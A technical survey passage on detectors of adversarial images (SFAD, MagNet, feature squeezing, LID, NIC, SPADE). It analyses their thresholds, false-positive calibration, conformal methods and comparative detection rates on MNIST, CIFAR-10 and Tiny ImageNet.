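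Each of the three classifiers returns ten class probabilities and a selection value. A fourth SelectiveNet classifier, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, takes the 30 probabilities as input and has the same role as the combiner in deep neural rejection.

### Three reasons to reject an image

SFAD checks each image with three modules and rejects it if any of them raises an alarm:

1. The selection module compares all four selection values with their thresholds and raises an alarm if any is too low.
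2. The confidence module raises an alarm if the fourth classifier's highest class probability is too low.
3. The mismatch module raises an alarm if the fourth classifier and the victim classifier choose different labels.

The mismatch module needs no threshold of its own, so the designer can only adjust how readily the other two reject clean images.

Suppose an attacker alters a handwritten 3 so that the victim classifier labels it 8 with 98% confidence. The first three selection values are 0.999, 0.998 and 0.997, and the fourth is 0.90. All four exceed the limits used on MNIST (0.995 for the first three classifiers and 0.7 for the fourth), so the image passes the selection module. The fourth classifier gives the label 3 a probability of 0.96, so the image also passes the confidence module if the threshold is 0.90. But the victim classifier's label is 8, so SFAD rejects the image because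 of the mismatch module.

If the attack had also made the fourth classifier predict 8 with 96% confidence, the image would have passed all three modules. SFAD therefore relies on an attack either making the new classifiers uncertain or leaving them with a different label from the victim classifier's.

On MNIST, Aldahdooh and colleagues set the selection module's target coverage to 1, which is odd because it pushes the selection values of all clean images towards 1 and does not train the module to single out difficult ones. The module then detects images whose values fall slightly below 1 for some other reason. On CIFAR-10 the target was 0.9, which leaves room for abstaining.

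### Detection by attack and module

The next table gives the share of successful attacks that each module flagged and that SFAD flagged in total. The attackers didn't know about the detector, and SFAD's thresholds rejected about 10% of clean images. The CW attack is the L∞ version. The threshold attack changes pixels within a set limit, and the spatial attack rotates and shifts the image. Neither uses the classifier's gradient.

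| Attack | MNIST, selection | MNIST, confidence | MNIST, mismatch | MNIST, SFAD | CIFAR-10, selection | CIFAR-10, confidence | CIFAR-10, mismatch | CIFAR-10, SFAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, average | 75% | 74% | 69% | 98% | 46% | 88% | 42% | 89% |
| PGD, ε = 0.05 | 57% | 59% | 74% | 99% | 34% | 43% | 0% | 58% |
| PGD, ε = 0.4 | 48% | 47% | 19% | 59% | 19% | 68% | 1% | 69% |
| DeepFool | 96% | 95% | 59% | 99% | 39% | 87% | 38% | 89% |
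| CW (L∞) | 69% | 70% | 74% | 98% | 47% | 82% | 44% | 87% |
| Threshold attack | 26% | 99% | 87% | 100% | 11% | 93% | 39% | 93% |
| Spatial attack | 88% | 88% | 41% | 97% | 60% | 88% | 54% | 93% |

On CIFAR-10, the confidence module alone catches most of the images that the three modules catch together. The other two add no more than six percentage points to the detection rate in these tests, except against PGD at ε = 0.05, where they add 14. On MNIST, the modules more often catch different images. Against CW, for example, the best single module flags 74% of the images, while all three together flag 98%.

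PGD is the hardest attack on both datasets. The mismatch module is almost useless against it on CIFAR-10, which means the fourth classifier nearly always assigns the same wrong label as the victim classifier. This seriously weakens the idea that disagreement reveals an attack. The new classifiers take their input from the victim classifier's last layers, which may retain little evidence of a dog once they represent it as a cat.

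Aldahdooh and colleagues report at least 89.8% accuracy against every white-box attack except PGD. That figure counts an altered image as a success if SFAD rejects it or if the victim classifier still labels it correctly. For CW on CIFAR-10, SFAD rejected 70% of the altered images, and the victim classifier correctly labelled another 20% that SFAD accepted. The figure also depends on averaging the FGSM results over five attack strengths, because accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 79% at the weakest strength.

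In a separate test, SFAD withstood the high confidence attack completely on MNIST but only 58% of the time on CIFAR-10.

### Which blocks matter

Aldahdooh's group also removed the processing blocks, one at a time and in combination. This table gives the share of altered images that either SFAD rejected or the victim classifier labelled correctly. The victim classifier labels almost no PGD images correctly at these strengths, so the values in the PGD columns are nearly the same as the detection rates.

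| Blocks in use | MNIST, PGD 0.4 | CIFAR-10, PGD 0.1 | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | CIFAR-10, CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 0.2% | 83.7% | 89.0% |
| Autoencoder only | 52.6% | 17.7% | 83.7% | 87.0% |
| Bottleneck only | 46.1% | 5.2% | 89.1% | 89.5% |
| Noise only | 42.6% | 0.2% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| Up- and down-sampling only | 41.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| All except autoencoder | 43.4% | 12.1% | 87.6% | 87.7% |
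| All except bottleneck | 47.7% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 89.3% |
| All except noise | 45.1% | 52.7% | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| All except up- and down-sampling | 46.6% | 61.5% | 88.0% | 88.1% |
| All four | 58.9% | 66.7% | 89.8% | 90.0% |

The blocks hardly affect the results for CW and improve those for DeepFool by about six points. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, they raise the detection rate from zero to about two-thirds. The autoencoder and the bottleneck matter most, but neither helps much alone.

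Without its processing blocks, SFAD accepted essentially every PGD image that fooled the victim classifier on CIFAR-10. If this version rejected the usual 10% of clean images, it rejected attacked images less often than clean ones. An attack therefore doesn't automatically lower the confidence of SFAD's classifiers, and SFAD depends on the processing blocks for that effect.

Using more than one layer also helped SFAD against every attack on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, it helped mainly against the stronger PGD attacks and the threshold and pixel attacks.

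### Attacks made on a different network

Aldahdooh and colleagues also tested grey-box attackers, who trained substitute networks and made their images on those. PGD gave sharply different results on the two datasets:

| PGD images made on | MNIST, ε = 0.2, rejected | MNIST, accepted and mislabelled | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1, rejected | CIFAR-10, accepted and mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim classifier | 68% | 32% | 67% | 33% |
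| First substitute | 55% | 1% | 13% | 82% |
| Second substitute | 73% | 3% | 10% | 86% |

On MNIST, the attackers were much less successful with a substitute classifier, because most of the images that SFAD accepted still got the correct label. On CIFAR-10, the attack was more successful when the attackers knew less about the victim classifier. The images still fooled the classifier, and SFAD rejected them only about as often as clean ones.

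A possible explanation is that PGD pushes the activations of the network it attacks to unusual extremes, which SFAD can recognise. Images made on a substitute model may fool the victim classifier while producing more ordinary activations. If so, the 67% detection rate for direct attacks depends on the attacker overshooting, as with the point at z = 6 in the earlier example.

### The two detectors compared

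Aldahdooh's group also ran both detectors on the same attacks. The FGSM and PGD figures are averages over several attack strengths. The square attack and HopSkipJump are black-box attacks.

| Attack | MNIST, deep neural rejection | MNIST, SFAD | CIFAR-10, deep neural rejection | CIFAR-10, SFAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 80% | 99% | 30% | 80% |
| PGD | 59% | 82% | 18% | 41% |
| CW | 58% | 98% | 44% | 88% |
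| High confidence attack | 90% | 99% | 30% | 46% |
| DeepFool | 96% | 100% | 30% | 90% |
| Square attack | 81% | 99% | 53% | 94% |
| HopSkipJump | 60% | 100% | 39% | 96% |
| Spatial attack | 88% | 98% | 56% | 93% |
| False positives | 10.0% | 10.8% | 10.0% | 10.9% |

SFAD did better than deep neural rejection against every attack, and its slightly higher false positive rate is not enough to explain the margins. However, SFAD's own developers ran the comparison, and they did not test attackers who know about the detector. Sotgiu's group had designed deep neural rejection with such attackers in mind.

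On CIFAR-10, both detectors had trouble with PGD and the high confidence attack, which can push the activations well into the region of the wrong class. That fits the assumption behind deep neural rejection, but the assumption doesn't explain why this detector caught only 30% of DeepFool images. DeepFool stops just past the boundary between two labels, where an image should still be far from typical members of its new class. On colour photographs, clean images of one class may be so spread out that many also lie near the boundary, and a threshold that accepts 90% of clean images then also accepts many DeepFool images.

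## How each detector sets its threshold

Deep neural rejection uses a threshold chosen to accept 90% of clean images. The thresholds of feature squeezing, MagNet and SFAD are also chosen to give a target false positive rate. LID and the natural scene statistics detector instead learn a boundary between clean and attacked images, and NIC learns a boundary around the clean ones.

| Detector | Rule | Target false positive rate | Data behind the threshold |
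|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | one threshold for the highest squeezer score | 5% | about 450 to 550 clean images per dataset |
| MagNet | a separate threshold for each test | MNIST: 0.1% per test; CIFAR-10: 0.5%, 1% and 1% | 5,000 clean images |
| Deep neural rejection | one threshold for the highest class score | 10% | clean images |
| SFAD | limits on selection values and confidence, plus a label comparison | about 10% in total | clean images |
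| LID | boundary from logistic regression | none | equal numbers of clean, noisy and attacked images |
| Natural scene statistics | boundary from an SVM | none | 1,000 clean and 1,000 PGD images |
| NIC | boundary from a one-class SVM | none, but ν limits the outliers in training | 60% of each dataset, clean images only |

### Aiming at a false positive rate

Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of clean images score above it. They decided against the common method of maximising accuracy on the training data because real traffic is mostly clean, and a detector with high accuracy on a balanced set could still raise too many false alarms.

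Meng and Chen let the operator choose MagNet's allowed false positive rate. They describe the threshold as the highest that keeps false positives below that rate, but they presumably mean the lowest, since raising the threshold makes false positives rarer. At a rate of 0.1%, each MNIST test may reject up to five of the 5,000 validation images.

Sotgiu and colleagues set their threshold to reject 10% of clean images, but they don't specify which images they used. If they used the test images, the 10% is a rate they chose rather than a measured result. They also plot accuracy under attack against the share of clean images rejected, which shows the effect of a stricter or looser threshold.

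Deep neural rejection uses the same threshold for every class, and an average rejection rate of 10% can hide large differences between classes. With two equally common classes, for example, the detector could reject 2% of one and 18% of the other.

SFAD's mismatch module uses up part of the allowed 10%, so if the fourth classifier and the victim classifier disagree on 3% of clean images, the other two modules can add only seven percentage points.

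### Learning a boundary from attacks

A supervised detector's false positive rate depends on the attacks in its training set. Suppose detector scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for clean images, 2 for images under a weak attack, and 4 for images under a strong attack. If the training set contains equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the best threshold is halfway between their means. Training on the weak attack therefore sets the threshold at 1, which flags about 16% of clean images, while training on the strong attack sets it at 2, which flags about 2%.

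| How the threshold is set | Threshold | Clean images flagged | Weak attacks flagged | Strong attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the weak attack | 1 | 15.9% | 84.1% | 99.9% |
| Trained on the strong attack | 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 97.7% |
| 5% of clean images | 1.64 | 5.0% | 63.9% | 99.1% |

The distribution of clean scores is the same in every row, yet changing the training attack raises the false positive rate from 2.3% to 15.9%. Meng and Chen reported this pattern for an earlier supervised detector.

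The designer of a supervised detector could keep the learned score but choose the threshold from clean images alone, which would control the false positive rate. The score would still depend on the attack used in training, so images from an unfamiliar attack might score lower than many clean images.

NIC avoids this problem by training on clean images only. But its setting ν limits only the fraction of training images that fall outside the boundary, and new clean images can fall outside it more often. To get a chosen false-positive rate, the designer would have to adjust the final boundary using clean images that NIC had not trained on.

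### Combining several tests

MagNet and SFAD reject an image if any of their tests rejects it. Suppose three tests each reject 5% of clean images and their errors are independent. A clean image then passes all three with probability 0.95³ = 0.857, so the combined detector rejects 14.3% of clean images. The combined rate would be 5% if all three tests rejected the same images, and 15% if no two tests rejected the same image. To keep the combined rate at 5% with independent errors, each test can reject only 1.7% of clean images.

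MagNet's three false-positive limits on CIFAR-10 add up to 2.5%. Xu's group rebuilt MagNet and measured a false-positive rate of 1.28%, which suggests that its tests often reject the same clean images. But this is weak evidence, because 1.28% was only about seven images in the group's experiment.

Feature squeezing doesn't require any assumption about overlap, because Xu's group set one threshold on the highest squeezer score.

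This method has its own cost. The table gives the threshold for each squeezer alone and for the maximum of all three:

| | 5-bit depth | Median smoothing | Non-local means | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 0.29 | 1.14 |
| ImageNet | 0.35 | 1.15 | 1.04 | 1.21 |

On CIFAR-10, the joint threshold is almost the same as the one for median smoothing, the squeezer that changes clean predictions the most. The other two squeezers must reach a score of 1.14 to trigger a rejection, three to four times their individual thresholds. The 5-bit squeezer alone would reject an image with a score of 0.60, but the joint detector would accept it if its other scores were no higher. This helps explain why adding two squeezers to median smoothing improved detection on CIFAR-10 by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, the 5-bit squeezer alone caught 96% of CW (L2) images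 that targeted the next label, while the joint detector caught 92%.

Xu's group suggested using different thresholds for different squeezers. One way to do this while still controlling the overall false-positive rate is to convert each score into the share of clean images that score at least as high. On CIFAR-10, a 5-bit score of 0.33 and a median score of 1.13 would both become about 5%. The detector would keep the smallest share for each image, and the designer would use clean images to set a single threshold for that share.

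### What the AUC leaves out

The AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. For example, two detectors can both have an AUC of 0.95 but score images differently. Detector A scores 90% of attacks higher than any clean image, but scores the other 10% exactly like clean images. Detector B scores 90% of clean images lower than any attack, but scores the other 10% exactly like attacks.

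| False positive rate | Detection rate, A | Detection rate, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.1% | 10% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 10% | 91.0% | 100% |

B is the better choice for an operator who can accept 10% false alarms, and A is better for one who can accept only 1%, though neither is preferable by AUC.

Feature squeezing shows a milder version of this on MNIST. Its AUC is 0.994, but its detection rate falls from 98% to 79% at the stricter threshold used for the comparison with MagNet. The false positive rate at that threshold is 0.4%, or about two of roughly 500 clean images, so the 79% detection rate is uncertain.

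### When attacks are rare

A detector with a false positive rate of 5% can still raise mostly false alarms if nearly all images are clean. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are adversarial and the detector catches 98% of them. It flags 98 adversarial images and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 1.9% of its 5,093 alarms are correct.

| Detection rate | False positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
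|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 10% | 98 | 9,990 | 1.0% |
| 98% | 5% | 98 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 79% | 0.4% | 79 | 400 | 16.5% |
| 98% | 0.1% | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |

The third row uses feature squeezing's results on MNIST at the lower rate. It shows 19 more missed attacks than the second row but about 4,600 fewer false alarms. Accuracy would be misleading here because a detector that never flags anything would be 99.9% accurate.

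Whether a 5% false-alarm rate is acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. It may be harmless if a camera takes another picture, but not if a person must inspect every flagged image. An operator who can identify the sender can wait for several alarms before acting. If alarms are independent, a client that sends 20 clean images has only a 1.6% chance of triggering four or more at a 5% rate. Feature squeezing flags about 20% of failed attacks on MNIST, so a client that sends 20 of them has a 59% chance of triggering four or more.

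A learned boundary also depends on the base rate of adversarial images in its training data. One third of LID's training images were adversarial. If its logistic regression outputs accurate probabilities for that mixture, a score of 0.5 means the measurements are twice as likely for an adversarial image as for a non-adversarial one. When only one image in 1,000 is adversarial, an image with that score has a 0.2% chance of being adversarial. The score would have to reach 0.998 for that chance to be 50%. This calculation also assumes that half of the non-adversarial images are noisy, as they were in training, which may not be true of real traffic.

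### How many clean images a low rate requires

A lower target reduces false alarms but makes the threshold depend on fewer images. The last column of the next table shows the range that would contain the true false positive rate 95% of the time, if new clean images came from the same source.

| Threshold | Clean images used | Images above the threshold | Likely true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet on MNIST, each test at 0.1% | 5,000 | 5 | 0.04% to 0.23% |
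| MagNet on CIFAR-10, a divergence test at 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 0.8% to 1.3% |
| Feature squeezing on MNIST at 5% | about 500 | 25 | 3% to 7% |

The uncertainty relative to the target is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of clean images above the threshold. To measure a 0.1% rate to within about a fifth of its value, a designer needs around 100 such images, or about 100,000 clean images in total. MNIST has 70,000 images and CIFAR-10 has 60,000, and the classifier needs most of them for training.

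Sampling error may also explain why feature squeezing's false positive rate on ImageNet was 8.3% instead of 5%. Xu's group had about 450 clean images for setting the threshold and a similar number for testing it. With samples of that size, a measured rate this high would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Chance is therefore a possible explanation, particularly since they tested three datasets, but not a very convincing one.

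### When the images or the classifier change

These calculations assume that the clean images a detector sees in use resemble the ones that set its threshold. If a new camera or a different kind of scene shifts the scores upwards, false alarms increase, and low rates increase the most in relative terms. If clean scores are normally distributed, a shift of half a standard deviation raises a 5% false-alarm rate to 12.6%, about two and a half times as high, and a 0.1% rate to 0.48%, nearly five times as high.

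LID's calibration data also differ from real traffic because, before training and testing the detector, its developers discarded the test images that the classifier mislabelled. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was 84.6% accurate, so this excluded about 15% of ordinary test images. Images that are hard to classify may well have unusual neighbours, which would make false alarms more common in use than in the experiments.

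A new classifier can also invalidate a threshold. Feature squeezing's joint threshold on MNIST is 0.0029, because the classifier is almost certain about nearly every clean digit. If squeezing lowers the top probability from 0.9990 to 0.9975, the score is 0.0030 and the detector rejects the image. Xu and colleagues report that an earlier version of their detector, tested on a different MNIST classifier, had a threshold of 0.3076, about a hundred times as high. The earlier version also combined its squeezers slightly differently, but an operator who replaces the classifier should expect to set the threshold again.

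Recalibrating on live traffic would adjust the threshold to such changes, but the traffic may contain attacks. Suppose 1% of it is adversarial and every adversarial image scores higher than any clean one. A threshold that flags the top 0.1% of traffic would then miss nine out of ten attacks, even though the detector ranks every image correctly. An attacker could cause this deliberately by sending many high-scoring images.

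### Modelling the extreme scores

*Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (Atienza, Labreuche and colleagues, 2025) presents SPADE, which fits a curve to the highest scores from clean images instead of counting the few images above a threshold. OOD (out-of-distribution) images are unlike the training data. The curve comes from extreme value theory, which shows that, under mild conditions, the largest values of a random quantity follow one of a small family of distributions, whatever the distribution of its ordinary values.

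SPADE's score is the distance between an image's activations and those of its k-th nearest training image in the predicted class. For each class, SPADE collects the distances that exceed a preset level t and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the excess. The probability that a distance Z above t exceeds it by more than z is

P(Z − t > z | Z > t) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is 0, the right-hand side becomes exp(−z/σ). A negative ξ means that distances have an upper limit, and a positive one means that very large distances are relatively common.

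Suppose 5% of clean distances exceed t = 1, and σ is 0.1. If only 0.1% of clean images are to exceed the threshold, it must leave one in 50 of those distances above it. With ξ = 0, the threshold is 1 + 0.1 × ln 50 = 1.39. With 5,000 clean images, this estimate uses the 250 largest distances, whereas simple counting depends on the top five. But the threshold also depends on the fitted shape, and would be 1.27 for ξ = −0.2 and 1.59 for ξ = 0.2.

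SPADE's setting, τ, applies only to the fitted distribution of extreme distances. Most clean images aren't extreme, so τ is not the false positive rate. In this example, rejecting the top 5% of the distances above t would reject only 0.25% of all clean images. SPADE also measures distances between images the classifier was trained on. New clean images may lie somewhat further from their neighbours, which would raise the actual false positive rate.

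Each class has its own fitted curve because some classes are more spread out than others. A single threshold, as used in deep neural rejection, could reject too many images from a varied class and accept too many unusual ones in a compact class. Separate curves address this problem but leave fewer images for each fit. Atienza and colleagues found that the estimated shape hardly changed when they used only part of the training set.

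They also prove a guarantee about small attacks. Suppose a change of size ε to the pixels can move the activations by at most Kε. To pass as another class, an altered training image must cross the gap between the classes and end up close enough to the new class for SPADE to accept it. With probability at least 1 − τ, SPADE therefore rejects the image unless

ε ≥ (distance between the classes − accepted distance) / K.

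Both distances here are estimates from the fitted extreme value models. If the classes are 1.0 apart, the accepted distance is 0.4 and K is 50, an attack needs a change of at least 0.012 to get through. If K is 5,000, that minimum falls to 0.00012, which makes the guarantee almost useless. Atienza and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and offer a version that uses a separate K for the region around each training image.

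SPADE was tested against FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, a set of attacks, with very small changes of 0.001 to 0.004. On CIFAR-10, it had an average AUC of 0.861 but rejected 54% of clean images when set to catch 95% of attacks. On CIFAR-100, its AUC was higher than that of a baseline that uses only the highest softmax probability (0.845 against 0.835), but at 95% detection the baseline rejected slightly fewer clean images (50.5% against 52.7%). A better model of the clean scores can make the false positive rate more predictable, but it can't separate attacks from clean images when their scores overlap.

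### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods give a guarantee about false alarms without fitting any distribution. Take n clean images that played no part in training the detector and compute their scores. For a new image, compute

p = (1 + number of clean scores at least as high as the new one) / (n + 1),

and reject it if p is no higher than the chosen rate. With 19 clean images and a rate of 5%, the detector rejects a new image only if it scores higher than all 19.

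The guarantee requires the new clean image and the n others to be exchangeable, meaning every order of their scores is equally likely. With n = 19, the new image has a 1 in 20 chance of scoring highest, so the false positive rate is at most 5%. The guarantee holds for any score, including the maximum of several squeezer scores or the output of a supervised detector.

In practice, the conformal rule differs very little from MagNet's. With 5,000 clean images and a target of 0.1%, MagNet sets its threshold at the sixth-highest score. A new clean image exceeds that score with an average probability of 6/5,001, or 0.12%. The conformal rule uses the fifth-highest score, which lowers the average probability to just below 0.1%.

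That average is over many possible sets of 5,000 images, so one particular set can give a higher rate. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, a designer would have to use the second-highest score. The method also can't extrapolate. With 500 clean images, p is never below 1/501, or about 0.2%, so a detector with a target of 0.1% would never reject anything. SPADE's curve can provide a threshold in that case, but only by assuming that the fitted shape is right.

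A conformal threshold limits the share of clean images rejected, but this guarantee no longer holds if the distribution of clean images changes, because new images are then not exchangeable with the calibration images. The threshold also doesn't guarantee that the detector catches attacks. If the limit is 5% and the score is random, the detector still rejects at most 5% of clean images, but it catches only about 5% of attacks.

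## The seven detectors tested on the same attacks

Comparing how many attacks the detectors catch requires running them on the same classifiers, images and attacks. In their review, Aldahdooh and colleagues tested all seven this way, along with an eighth detector from Feinman and colleagues that combines kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty.

### Four classifiers and three kinds of attacker

The review uses one victim classifier per dataset. Small networks of six to eight layers correctly labelled 98.7% of clean images on MNIST, 95.0% on SVHN and 89.1% on CIFAR-10. For Tiny ImageNet, Aldahdooh's group adapted DenseNet201, a much deeper network pretrained on ImageNet. It labelled only 65% correctly.

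White-box attackers used the victim classifier's gradients to run FGSM, BIM, PGD, CW, DeepFool and JSMA. Grey-box attackers ran nearly the same attacks on a substitute network. Black-box attackers worked without gradients. Besides the spatial attack, they had three others:

- The square attack adds coloured squares at random positions.
- HopSkipJump follows the boundary between two labels in search of a small change.
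- The pixel attack alters a few pixels.

Every attack was untargeted, and no attacker knew about the detectors. The detection rates cover only attacks that fooled the victim classifier.

The grey-box test is easier for the attacker than its name suggests. Under the review's definition, a grey-box attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture, but on the three smaller datasets the substitute had the same architecture as the victim, apart from one extra layer that switches off random neurons during training. The substitute was a different kind of network only on Tiny ImageNet.

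The detectors also had unequal access to adversarial examples. Aldahdooh's group trained the LID and density detectors separately for each attack, on 70% of the test images, and tested them on the other 30%. The natural scene statistics (NSS) detector was trained on PGD alone, and the other five used only clean images. False positive rates differed as well. Feature squeezing flagged about 5% of clean images, and deep neural rejection and NIC flagged about 10%. MagNet was set to flag 5% on the colour datasets but flagged less than 1%.

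### Results on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet

These are the detection rates for eight of the attacks on CIFAR-10:

| CIFAR-10 | Density and uncertainty | LID | NSS | Feature squeezing | MagNet | Deep neural rejection | SFAD | NIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 35% | 53% | 88% | 29% | 1% | 32% | 68% | 44% |
| PGD, L2 0.5 | 55% | 78% | 14% | 45% | 1% | 11% | 11% | 97% |
| PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 92% | 94% | 57% | 8% | 1% | 11% | 29% | 100% |
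| CW (L∞) | 21% | 65% | 27% | 56% | 13% | 44% | 88% | 62% |
| DeepFool | 54% | 64% | 50% | 39% | 57% | 30% | 90% | 85% |
| JSMA | 59% | 82% | 47% | 78% | 1% | 53% | 95% | 52% |
| Square attack | 0% | 86% | 1% | 18% | 94% | 53% | 94% | 62% |
| HopSkipJump | 28% | 88% | 21% | 84% | 1% | 39% | 96% | 68% |
| False positives | 0–9% | 2–21% | 7% | 5% | 1% | 10% | 11% | 10% |

On Tiny ImageNet, Aldahdooh's group left out deep neural rejection because its support vector machines took too long to train:

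| Tiny ImageNet | Density and uncertainty | LID | NSS | Feature squeezing | MagNet | SFAD | NIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 8/255 | 5% | 0% | 84% | 23% | 1% | 50% | 100% |
| PGD, L2 0.5 | 0% | 63% | 21% | 52% | 1% | 20% | 100% |
| PGD, L∞ 8/255 | 81% | 91% | 58% | 10% | 1% | 8% | 100% |
| CW (L∞) | 0% | 0% | 32% | 25% | 8% | 68% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 31% | 27% | 37% | 1% | 72% | 100% |
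| JSMA | 1% | 0% | 17% | 29% | 2% | 99% | 100% |
| Square attack | 33% | 89% | 95% | 26% | 82% | 76% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 0% | 60% | 49% | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| False positives | 0–5% | 0–29% | 22–23% | 5% | 1% | 16% | 10% |

A detection rate means little unless it exceeds the false positive rate. On CIFAR-10, SFAD flagged 11% of the L2 PGD images and 11% of the clean ones, so its flags did not help distinguish the two. On Tiny ImageNet, it flagged 8% of the L∞ PGD images and 16% of the clean ones.

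Where LID has a detection rate of 0% on Tiny ImageNet, its false positive rate is also 0%, because it classified every image as clean. These zeros show that LID failed to separate adversarial images from the others. Its training set contains one clean and one noisy image for each adversarial one, so a logistic regression that cannot separate the two classes predicts the larger one, which is non-adversarial.

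NIC's perfect column may come from a badly scaled kernel, so it is weak evidence that NIC is the best detector there.

### Why stronger attacks help some detectors and defeat others

PGD produces the largest reversals. The next table follows three detectors on CIFAR-10 as the attack gets stronger, first with images made on the victim classifier (white box), then with images made on the substitute (grey box):

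| PGD limit | LID, white | LID, grey | Density, white | Density, grey | Squeezing, white | Squeezing, grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.25 | 31% | 16% | 37% | 59% | 74% | 52% |
| L2, 0.5 | 78% | 13% | 55% | 11% | 45% | 61% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 94% | 3% | 92% | 2% | 8% | 46% |
| L∞, 16/255 | 99% | 1% | 100% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 15% |

In the white-box columns, LID and density detect stronger attacks better, while feature squeezing detects them worse. A stronger PGD attack gives the wrong label a larger lead that remains after squeezing. It probably also pushes the victim's activations to more unusual values, which LID and density can detect.

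Images made on the substitute probably lack those extremes, so LID and density detect little unusual about them. The victim probably also classifies them by a smaller margin, which would explain why squeezing changes more of the predictions. LID's training also makes these images harder for it to detect. The review gives the same false positive rates for both kinds of attacker, which suggests that it reused the detectors trained on white-box images.

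LID has a serious weakness despite its good white-box results. An attacker who trains a near copy of the classifier can reduce LID's detection of L∞ PGD from 94% to 3% without knowing anything about the detector.

SFAD does well against attacks that often stop soon after the label changes, such as CW and DeepFool, but poorly against PGD, which continues past that point and produces a confident wrong answer. Attacking through a substitute network can also raise or lower SFAD's detection rate. On Tiny ImageNet, where the substitute differed greatly from the victim, detection of L∞ PGD at 8/255 rose from 8% to 58%. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, where the substitute was a near copy, it fell from 53% to 9%. Images made on a very different network may fool the victim only narrowly, while those made on a near copy may fool it confidently without the extreme activations of a direct attack.

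MagNet's results depend on how much the attack changes the pixels. On CIFAR-10, it detected 3% of FGSM images at 16/255 and 100% at 32/255. It also detected 94% of images from the square attack, whose coloured patches are hard for an autoencoder to reproduce, but only 1% from HopSkipJump, which makes much smaller changes. Even a clean photograph has a sizeable reconstruction error, which makes a faint perturbation hard to detect. Digits are easier to reconstruct, so MagNet detected every FGSM and BIM image on MNIST.

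However, the review tested a reduced version of MagNet that measured only the reconstruction error. It left out the reformer, as well as the comparison of softmax predictions that Meng and Chen had added for CIFAR-10. These omissions and the unexpectedly strict threshold make MagNet look worse on colour images than the full system would.

LID's results vary across datasets more than its principle suggests. It caught 88% of HopSkipJump images on CIFAR-10 and none on Tiny ImageNet. The large number of classes is the more likely reason, as it was for LID's weak results on CIFAR-100. Aldahdooh and colleagues argue instead that HopSkipJump leaves images at a boundary, where distances are hard to estimate, but that is equally true on CIFAR-10.

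The NSS detector's detection rates vary most on the spatial attack, with 12% on MNIST and 99.9% on SVHN. The attack could rotate images by up to 60 degrees on both datasets. Rotation may leave empty corners, which would stand out in a photograph of a house number but not against the black background of a digit. The 0.06% detection rate on Tiny ImageNet doesn't fit this explanation well, although the rotations there were smaller.

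### How the choice of attacks affects the averages

The review also averages each detector's results by dataset and type of attacker:

| | Density and uncertainty | LID | NSS | Feature squeezing | MagNet | Deep neural rejection | SFAD | NIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, white box | 53% | 76% | 77% | 95% | 79% | 67% | 90% | 100% |
| MNIST, grey box | 51% | 69% | 86% | 95% | 88% | 66% | 93% | not run |
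| MNIST, black box | 64% | 67% | 54% | 94% | 69% | 70% | 99% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, white box | 46% | 67% | 48% | 44% | 10% | 27% | 52% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, grey box | 26% | 30% | 47% | 45% | 14% | 29% | 66% | not run |
| CIFAR-10, black box | 34% | 89% | 23% | 48% | 24% | 46% | 93% | 58% |
| SVHN, white box | 49% | 59% | 54% | 35% | 40% | 34% | 50% | 86% |
| SVHN, grey box | 24% | 46% | 51% | 33% | 18% | 38% | 56% | not run |
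| SVHN, black box | 77% | 68% | 68% | 75% | 24% | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| Tiny ImageNet, white box | 31% | 46% | 45% | 29% | 1% | not run | 35% | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet, grey box | 8% | 13% | 53% | 25% | 1% | not run | 66% | not run |
| Tiny ImageNet, black box | 12% | 41% | 43% | 28% | 23% | not run | 74% | 100% |

NIC has the highest white-box average on every dataset, and SFAD does best against grey-box attackers except on MNIST, where feature squeezing is slightly ahead. But these averages depend heavily on which attacks the review included. Ten of the 18 white-box tests on CIFAR-10 use PGD or the closely related BIM, the attacks that NIC detects best and SFAD detects worst.

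The attacks fall into six families: FGSM, PGD with BIM, CW, the high confidence attack, DeepFool and JSMA. If each family counted equally instead, the averages on CIFAR-10 would be 72% for SFAD (52% in the review), 70% for NIC (79%) and 68% for LID (67%). SFAD would have the highest average of the three instead of the lowest, but the three would be too close to rank.

Subtracting each detector's false positive rate from its original CIFAR-10 average also changes the order. NIC still leads with 69 points, followed by LID with 57, but SFAD drops to 41, level with the NSS detector and just below density and uncertainty. This correction is crude because detection and false positives don't rise by equal amounts. A proper comparison would set every detector to the same false positive rate.

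### Training cost, storage and delay

Aldahdooh's group gave each detector rough ratings for cost:

| Detector | Training | Added storage | Delay per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and uncertainty | slow | very small | very small |
| LID | slower | very small | very small |
| Natural scene statistics | moderate | very small | none |
| Feature squeezing | very low | none | moderate |
| MagNet | moderate | moderate | small |
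| Deep neural rejection | high | high | none |
| SFAD | moderate | high | none |
| NIC | high | high | high |

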